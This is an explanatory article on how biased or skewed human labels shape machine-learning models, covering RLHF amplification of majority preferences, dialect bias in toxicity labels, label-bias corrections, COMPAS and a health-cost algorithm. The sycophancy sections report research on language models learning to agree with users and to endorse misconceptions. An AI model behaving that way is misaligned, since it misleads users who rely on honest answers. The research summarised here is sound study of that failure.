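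Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The best fit gives A a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A language model that simply maximised the score would give A every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off is

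$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the original model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred A. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A 98% of the time and B only 2%, although 40% of raters preferred B.

Whether this does harm depends on why the raters split. If A is correct and 40% of the choices were careless mistakes, going from 60% to 98% removes noise, as Goldberg's formulas did. But it removes a real preference if 40% of people consistently want something else. The totals are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell which one applies without recording who made each choice.

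Most raters may prefer an answer that only a minority of users prefer. Suppose 70% of younger people and 20% of older people prefer A. If 80% of the raters are young, 60% of raters choose A. But if half the users are older, only 45% of users prefer it. A model trained on ratings from a representative sample of users, with the same penalty, would produce A 12% of the time instead of 98%.

### Whose opinions tuned models reflect

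Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They gave the models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and compared each model's spread of answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their score is 1 if the two spreads are identical and 0 if they are as far apart as the answer scale allows. The table compares davinci, which had learned only from text, with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model tuned with human feedback:

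| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched all four groups less well, and the match fell most for very conservative people and those on low incomes. The general decline probably has much to do with the model's narrow answers. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas even people of the same party disagree. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. The 60 to 40 calculation would lead us to expect such narrow answers.

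The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the raters described in the company's paper on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. Those raters were mostly young and had college degrees. Hardly any were 65 or over, a group that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues don't conclude that the raters caused the pattern, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated its commercial models. The models tested date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are of historical interest.

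### Changing the raters

Researchers need to know who the raters are to find out what difference they make. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and had them talk to 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, often about values or a controversial subject, and rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale.

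The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts are due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants often differed on which of the top ten models was best.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a panel choose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that the US population as a whole liked less than the models mixed panels chose. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that did slightly better on average across the population but worse for non-white people. When even the most popular model appeared with three others, it was an American participant's first choice only 45% of the time. The participants all spoke English and were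 still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

If no single model suits most people, a developer could adapt a model to each user. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data for experiments with this kind of personalised training.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained separate models on different groups' ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate the same set of answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 percentage points on toxicity. Models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 5.0 points on emotional awareness, and those trained on white and Black participants' ratings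 differed by 4.7. These figures are averages, and people often disagreed with others in their own group. Agreement within groups on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Many developers combine the ratings for each answer by majority vote before training, which exaggerates the majority's preference. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a panel of three will choose it 65% of the time, and a larger panel will choose it even more often. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Keeping every rating also provides about three times as many training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

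Diverse raters aren't enough to capture diverse preferences if the answers they choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a grieving user who might want either religious comfort or secular advice. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious rater can't express a preference for religious comfort by choosing among them.

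A survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India found wide disagreement within every country over answers written to express different values. Twenty-one language models were then given the same prompts, and nearly all their English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that included only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking it to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

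This also made the preferences easier to learn. Standard training methods failed to pick up traditional values from PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 models. The same methods succeeded when a single model had written deliberately varied answers. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. Giving more weight to under-represented raters couldn't have achieved this, because the data didn't include the comparisons they needed to make.

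### Dialect mistaken for offence

Raters can also make systematic mistakes when judging whether a message is offensive. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that online workers had labelled. Tweets with more features of African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). Many of these tweets contained words that are offensive when outsiders use them but friendly or neutral among speakers of the dialect.

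Sap and colleagues trained a model on each collection. Among tweets that the raters had not labelled offensive, the first model wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English. These error rates are measured against the raters' labels, so any bias in the labels is additional. The model seems to have relied on the dialect's vocabulary even in tweets that the raters had not labelled offensive. On a separate collection, both models were more than twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English. Calling this difference bias assumes that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues state but don't test.

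The mistake depended partly on what the raters knew. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, raters who saw only the text said that 42.5% of those in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers told raters the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they encouraged raters to consider the author's likely race. Some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the drop doesn't prove that their judgement improved.

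### Learning the annotator

A model may also learn the habits of a few individuals. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three sets of language exercises written by online workers. One set, OpenBookQA, has 5,457 science questions from 84 people, the most productive of whom wrote nearly a quarter. Adding the writer's identity to each question raised a model's accuracy from 52% to 56%. Even without that information, the model could often identify the writer from the wording, and it was good at recognising the most productive one.

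Geva and colleagues tested whether a model had learned science or the habits of the people who wrote its training questions. They held out all the questions by five of the less productive writers. In five such tests, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. The held-out questions might have been harder, so they also held out a single productive writer and then moved some of that person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had lacked familiarity with the writer's style more than knowledge of science. The effect was marginal in a much larger data set with over 400,000 examples.

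These people wrote questions, whereas raters only choose between answers, so raters' individual habits show less in the data. Still, a reward model could learn the tastes of a few very active raters, and a random test set would not reveal this. Developers can check for it by holding out all the ratings from some raters, just as they can hold out whole schools.

### A preference for agreement

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, which could teach a model sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from online workers. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching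 the user's views was one of the best predictors, but raters also favored more truthful answers. No single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

Training can amplify even a lead that small. If raters prefer the agreeable answer in 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, the formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a model that produces the agreeable answer 92% of the time.

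Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters were also less reliable on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the false beliefs and weren't allowed to look anything up, so at least some of their wrong choices came from failing to spot the error rather than from enjoying flattery.

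More recent work finds a weaker preference that varies with the raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They examined comparisons from Anthropic's workers, from visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena and from Community Alignment, and recorded whether the user's claim was valid. The last column gives the lead of the more agreeable answer when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim:

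| Data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Lead on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Visitors to Chatbot Arena often rewarded agreement where it was least appropriate, while Community Alignment's raters slightly penalised it. The three projects also used different prompts and instructions, so differences among the raters may not fully explain the different results.

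Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how often 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. Personalisation may therefore serve minorities better but also lead to more flattery.

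Sycophancy may come mainly from sources other than raters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. On three tests, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the opinion test, which offered two options, models trained only on text sided with the user more than 70% of the time. Most of the later increase came from training on example answers.

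This moves much of the responsibility from raters to the developers who choose the examples. However, if chatbots already trained on ratings wrote some of those examples, the examples could reflect raters' preferences. The models were also far smaller than leading commercial ones, whose developers may train more heavily on preferences.

### Must a strong model copy a weak teacher?

Language models increasingly know things that their raters don't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, tested whether a capable model has to copy the mistakes of a less capable teacher. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student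 recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the same large model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the model trained on correct labels.

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. In predicting human preferences between chatbot answers, the task a reward model performs, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

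The larger model probably succeeded in these cases because it had already learned most of what it needed from text, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. Burns and colleagues built on this by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the largest gap between teacher and student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method could backfire if the error comes from the student itself, for example from a stereotype it learned from text.

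### Random and systematic mistakes

Whether a student can become more accurate than its teacher depends heavily on whether the teacher's errors are random, and so average out, or systematic. If a teacher mislabels a random 20% of yes-or-no questions, a student that learns the most common label for each kind of question will get everything right. If the teacher is instead wrong about every question on one topic, and that topic makes up 20% of the questions, a student that learns this false rule will be right 80% of the time, like the teacher.

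Burns and colleagues confirmed this with artificial teachers. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When equally accurate labels came from a simplified version of the student, whose mistakes it could easily reproduce, the student barely improved on them. In another test, they made copying trivial by adding the teacher's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and was only about 5% even with the reward for confidence.

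A small model's mistakes fall between these extremes. They aren't random, but larger students copied them less than smaller students did, apparently because the mistakes were hard for them to predict. Students also copied more as training went on. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's errors.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical support for these findings. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 units and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. A student that copies its teacher perfectly never disagrees with it, so improvement is not guaranteed. The paper concludes that the teacher must already be reasonably good and that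 developers should avoid training the student for too long.

In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a systematic bias grew with training, although the judge was an AI and the model being trained was a small Llama model. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. One judge was instructed to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one model with a judge that favoured it and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. Models trained with judges that favoured the values agreed inappropriately more often than those trained with the opposite judges, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps and 3.0 points after 1,000. Values picked at random had no consistent effect.

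Human raters' biases are probably easy for a model to copy. A few words are often enough to identify a dialect, and the user's message often states the opinion that a flattering answer would repeat. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated a small model's errors, because models learn from so much human writing. A strong model may therefore correct its raters' careless mistakes while learning to predict their prejudices very accurately.

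## Detecting and correcting biased labels

A model that predicts its raters' prejudices accurately will also score well when a developer tests it on those raters' labels. Correcting the model then makes it look worse. Suppose examiners mark 100 pupils in each of two groups, and half of each group deserves to pass. The examiners mark group A correctly but fail 20 of the 50 pupils in group B who deserve to pass. One model copies the examiners, and a corrected one gives every pupil the right result:

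| Pupils | True label | Recorded label | Copying model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 50 in A | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 30 in B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 20 in B | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 50 in B | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The copying model is 100% accurate against the recorded labels and the corrected model 90%, but these figures are reversed against the true labels. Comparing the groups' error rates using the recorded labels doesn't expose the problem either, because the copying model makes no errors in either group and so looks fair. The corrected model passes 29% of the pupils in B who are recorded as failing (20 of 70) and none of those in A, so an auditor might accuse it of favouring B.

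### Fairness and accuracy on better labels

Researchers often report that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Some of this trade-off may come from scoring models on biased labels. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that there are always ideal distributions of data on which the best fairness and the best accuracy can be achieved together. The proof doesn't show that such a distribution describes the real world, so whether biased labels explain the trade-off is partly an empirical question.

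To test a correction for biased labels, researchers need data with both biased and better labels. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, describe one such data set, which adds people's guesses about how pupils did to Portuguese school records of their actual results. The people guessing were biased against men. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, trained models on the guesses for 856 pupils, using several methods meant to make models fairer. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that had done better on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The data set is small, and the actual results may also contain some bias.

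In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) took real data with little discrimination and added known biases to the training set but not the test set. They too found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the unbiased test set. This approach allows much larger tests, but it treats the original labels as fair.

### How little label error can overturn a finding

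When better labels aren't available, an auditor can still ask how wrong the recorded labels would have to be to change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. But rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, partly because some people reoffend without getting caught.

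Suppose 400 of 1,000 white defendants are rearrested, and the tool had rated 192 of them low-risk. It missed 48% of them, which is also the COMPAS figure for white defendants. If another 120 reoffended without being arrested, the true share it missed is anywhere from $192/520 = 37\%$ to $312/520 = 60\%$, depending on whether it had rated those 120 high-risk or low-risk. In general, if the tool rates a share $p_{\text{low}}$ of all defendants low-risk who are then rearrested, a share $p_{\text{high}}$ high-risk who are then rearrested, and a further share $\alpha$ reoffends undetected,

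$$\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{p_{\text{low}}+p_{\text{high}}+\alpha} \;\le\; \text{true share missed} \;\le\; \frac{p_{\text{low}}+\alpha}{p_{\text{low}}+p_{\text{high}}+\alpha}$$

Fogliato and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that police caught every Black reoffender, so $\alpha$ measures how many more white reoffenders escaped arrest. The finding that COMPAS scores mean the same for both races could fail if $\alpha$ were 4%. At 7%, it could fail whatever the undetected reoffenders' scores. In another version of the test, 20 undetected reoffenders were enough for the finding to fail if they all scored 8 out of 10. When the researchers allowed at most 10% of the reoffenders at any score to be undetected, it took 30 for the finding to fail.

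Label error can also make an unbiased model appear biased. A risk model built from Pennsylvania sentencing records overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. But if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the model could have been equally accurate about reoffending for both races.

These are worst cases, and undetected reoffenders are unlikely to all have the same score. But Fogliato and colleagues point out that the observed data generally can't rule out such patterns. Assuming too little error is the opposite mistake. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which applies this kind of analysis to several types of bias, warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security.

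### Reweighting the examples

Correcting the labels takes stronger assumptions. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels meet some fairness criterion, such as equal pass rates, and that the labellers tried to be accurate. The recorded labels are then the closest possible version of the true ones that has a given amount of bias. If "closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, it follows that

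$$P_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{recorded}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Bigl(\sum_k \lambda_k\, c_k(x,y)\Bigr)$$

Each $c_k$ expresses a fairness criterion for one group, and $\lambda_k$ sets the size of the correction. With one disfavoured group and a criterion of equal pass rates, the algorithm gives that group's examples the weights

$$w_{\text{pass}} = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{1+e^{\lambda}}, \qquad w_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}$$

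and everyone else's examples a weight of one half. It starts with $\lambda = 0$, trains a model, raises $\lambda$ if the model passes too few of the group, and repeats. No label changes, which may matter legally, since a court could regard training on altered labels as using false data.

Suppose pupils in the group who share certain features have a 60% chance of deserving a pass, but the examiners passed only three in seven of them. With $e^{\lambda} = 2$, each pass gets a weight of 2/3 and each fail a weight of 1/3. Three passes then count for 2 and four fails for 4/3, so the weighted pass rate is 2 / (2 + 4/3) = 60%.

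The correction multiplies the odds of a pass by the same factor for everyone in the group, but prejudice may not reduce everyone's odds by the same factor. If examiners fail a random half of the group's deserving pupils, the odds of a pass fall by a factor of 11 for pupils with a 90% chance of deserving one but by only 2.25 for those with a 20% chance, so no single $\lambda$ restores both.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Measured against the true labels, an uncorrected model was 88.2% accurate, the reweighted model 96.2%, and a model trained on the true labels 97.9%. They had specified in the algorithm that 10% of the digits should be 2s, but a developer with real records wouldn't know the equivalent figure. On the COMPAS data, they could score the models only against recorded rearrests.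 The version that equalised positive predictions raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%, but it's impossible to tell from those figures whether the model got worse or the labels were wrong.

### Requiring equal true positive rates

In Blum and Stangl's example, prejudiced assessors record 40% of one group's successes as failures, and the classifier with the fewest errors on these labels rejects the whole group. Blum and Stangl propose requiring equal opportunity, which means the classifier must accept the same share of recorded successes in both groups (equal true positive rates). A classifier that rejects everyone in the disfavoured group must then also reject everyone in the other group, where the labels are correct, so it makes many errors there.

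This works because the assessors mislabel successes at random. The successes that remain on record are typical of all the group's successes, so a classifier that treats the true successes equally also meets the requirement on the biased data. Let $r$ be the disfavoured group's share of the population, $\eta$ the chance that even the best classifier is wrong about a person, and $\nu$ the share of the group's successes that the assessors record as failures. Some records may also be missing, so let $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ be the shares of the group's successes and failures that remain in the data. The requirement recovers the best classifier if

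$$\begin{aligned}
(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\bigl[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_-\bigr] &> 0 \\
(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\bigl[(1-\eta)\beta_- - \eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\bigr] &> 0
\end{aligned}$$

If the first condition fails, the classifier rejects everyone, and if the second fails, it accepts everyone. With $\eta$ at 0.2, as in the earlier example, no missing records and two groups of equal size, the method works until the assessors mislabel 75% of the group's successes. If the group is at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below a quarter, it works at any mislabelling rate below 100%.

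Other remedies succeed less often. The table shows which can recover the best classifier:

| Requirement or method | Successes missing | Successes mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal true and false positive rates | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting to equal success rates | Yes | Yes | No |

Requiring equal false positive rates fails for the same reason that the corrected exam model seemed to favour group B. Reweighting fails when two biases cancel out in a group's success rate. Suppose a group has 200 successes and 600 failures. Two-thirds of the failures are missing from the data, leaving 200 failures, and assessors record half of the successes as failures. The data then show 100 successes among 400 people, which is the correct rate of a quarter, so there seems to be nothing to correct.

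The proof also assumes unlimited data, equal true success rates in both groups and a best classifier that is equally accurate for both. If assessors mostly mislabel borderline successes, the recorded successes are no longer typical. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax some of these assumptions by letting the chance of an error vary from person to person. They also show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are both necessary and sufficient in the original setting, and work out when requiring equal acceptance rates would succeed.

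Practical results are mixed. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) tested fairness methods by adding both kinds of bias to the training data but not the test data. Many standard methods became much less fair and less accurate as the bias grew, although a few simple ones, including a form of reweighting, held up well. An ordinary model trained on the right data often beat most fairness methods trained on biased data.

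### Estimating results for untested patients

Chang and Wiens propose a correction for records that count untested patients as healthy. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between filling in missing values and refitting the model. They first train one model of illness on tested patients only and another that estimates each patient's chance of getting a test. Tested patients keep their test results as labels, and each untested patient gets the illness model's current estimate as a provisional label. They then retrain the illness model on all patients, and repeat the labeling and retraining until the estimates settle.

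For a patient with result or provisional label $q$, recorded diagnosis $\tilde y$ and new estimate $\hat y$, the loss is

$$\ell(q, \hat y) + q\,\ell(\tilde y,\ \hat y\,\hat t)$$

The first part keeps the estimate close to the label. The second compares the recorded diagnosis with the chance that the patient is both ill and tested. It lowers the estimate for untested patients, and lowers it more for the kinds of patients doctors usually test, so the reduction is smaller for groups that doctors undertest. The second part alone would lower an untested patient's provisional label from 30% to 24.5% if $\hat t$ were 0.8, but only to 26.6% if it were 0.5.

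The method assumes that tests are accurate, that illness doesn't depend on group once the recorded features are known, and that doctors have no relevant information beyond the records. It also can't learn about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

In the simulations where doctors tested a quarter of patients, the method had a typical AUC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.815 from training only on tested patients. But its worst AUC was much higher, at 0.768 compared with 0.623. Chang and Wiens also measured the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which is zero if the model detects the same share of ill patients in each group at every false-alarm rate. The method's typical area was 0.030, the smallest of any they compared.

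On the sepsis records, for which the testing policies were invented, the method reached an AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 for a model trained on all the true labels. Its gap between Black and white patients was 0.105. Three alternatives had smaller gaps, but one of them ranked patients worse than chance. The test set had only about 1,060 patients, so small differences may be due to luck.

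### Predicting illness instead of cost

Sometimes the developer can simply choose a better label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to find patients for extra-care programmes. The tool didn't use race. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its label was the cost of their care in the following year.

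The tool predicted cost without favouring either race, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Patients with scores in the top 3% were enrolled automatically, and at that cutoff Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

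The researchers trained three new models on the same features with different labels, again without race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

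Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the original tool's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model could know in advance, so its result is a better measure of the problem than of what a new label would achieve.

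The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the new label still understates their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by checking laboratory results and blood pressure, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

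### What recorded labels cannot reveal

In the exam example, the records show that 50% of group A passed and 30% of group B. Perhaps half of B deserved to pass and the examiners failed 40% of those pupils. Or perhaps only 30% deserved to pass and the examiners marked everyone correctly. The records would be identical, so no calculation based on them alone can tell which is true. If $\nu(x)$ is the share of deserving pupils in group B with features $x$ whom the examiners fail, and they never pass anyone undeserving,

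$$P(\text{recorded pass} \mid x) = \bigl(1-\nu(x)\bigr)\,P(\text{deserves to pass} \mid x)$$

The data determine only the product on the right, not its individual factors. A recorded pass rate of 30% fits any true rate from 30% to 100%. Adding features doesn't determine the true rate, because the equation holds separately for every combination of features.

The corrections rely on assumptions about the unknown true labels. Jiang and Nachum's method requires the true labels to meet the chosen fairness criterion, and Blum and Stangl's proof requires the groups to have equal true success rates. Suppose equal pass rates would mean passing 50 pupils in group B. Reweighting the data to equalise pass rates corrects the bias if 50 deserve to pass, but if only 30 do, it passes 20 who should fail. Chang and Wiens have real test results for some patients, but still have to assume that untested patients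 are similar to tested patients with the same features.

### Data that can settle the question

Dutta and colleagues derive conditions under which collecting more data can ease the conflict between fairness and accuracy. More labels from the same examiners wouldn't help here, but a random audit would. The school authority could have independent experts re-mark 100 randomly chosen failed papers from each group, without telling them the pupil's group or original mark. About 29 of the papers from group B would deserve a pass if the examiners were prejudiced, but almost none would if the groups really differed. Comparing the results for the two groups allows for ordinary marking errors. However, the experts must not share the examiners' prejudice, and they may guess a pupil's group from handwriting or dialect.

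When a decision prevents the outcome from being recorded, re-marking isn't possible, and someone has to accept some people who would normally be rejected. The prejudiced manager hired half of the women, and 70% of those succeeded. Suppose the company also hires 100 of the rejected women at random and 30 succeed. The estimate for all the women is then 50%, with a standard error of about 2 points. A bank or employer can afford a small trial like this, and one company did something similar when it granted interviews at random or to learn about unfamiliar applicants. A court can't release dangerous defendants to collect data, but it can compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases.

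Having several raters label each item helps separate noise from bias. If four examiners agree on a set of essays and a fifth consistently gives one group 4 marks fewer, the authority can identify the fifth examiner and correct those marks. If all five take 4 marks off that group, their agreement will hide the bias. To detect a shared bias, the authority can put different names on copies of the same essay and assign the copies to examiners at random. Any average difference in marks must then come from the names, though the test won't reveal prejudice against a group's style of writing.
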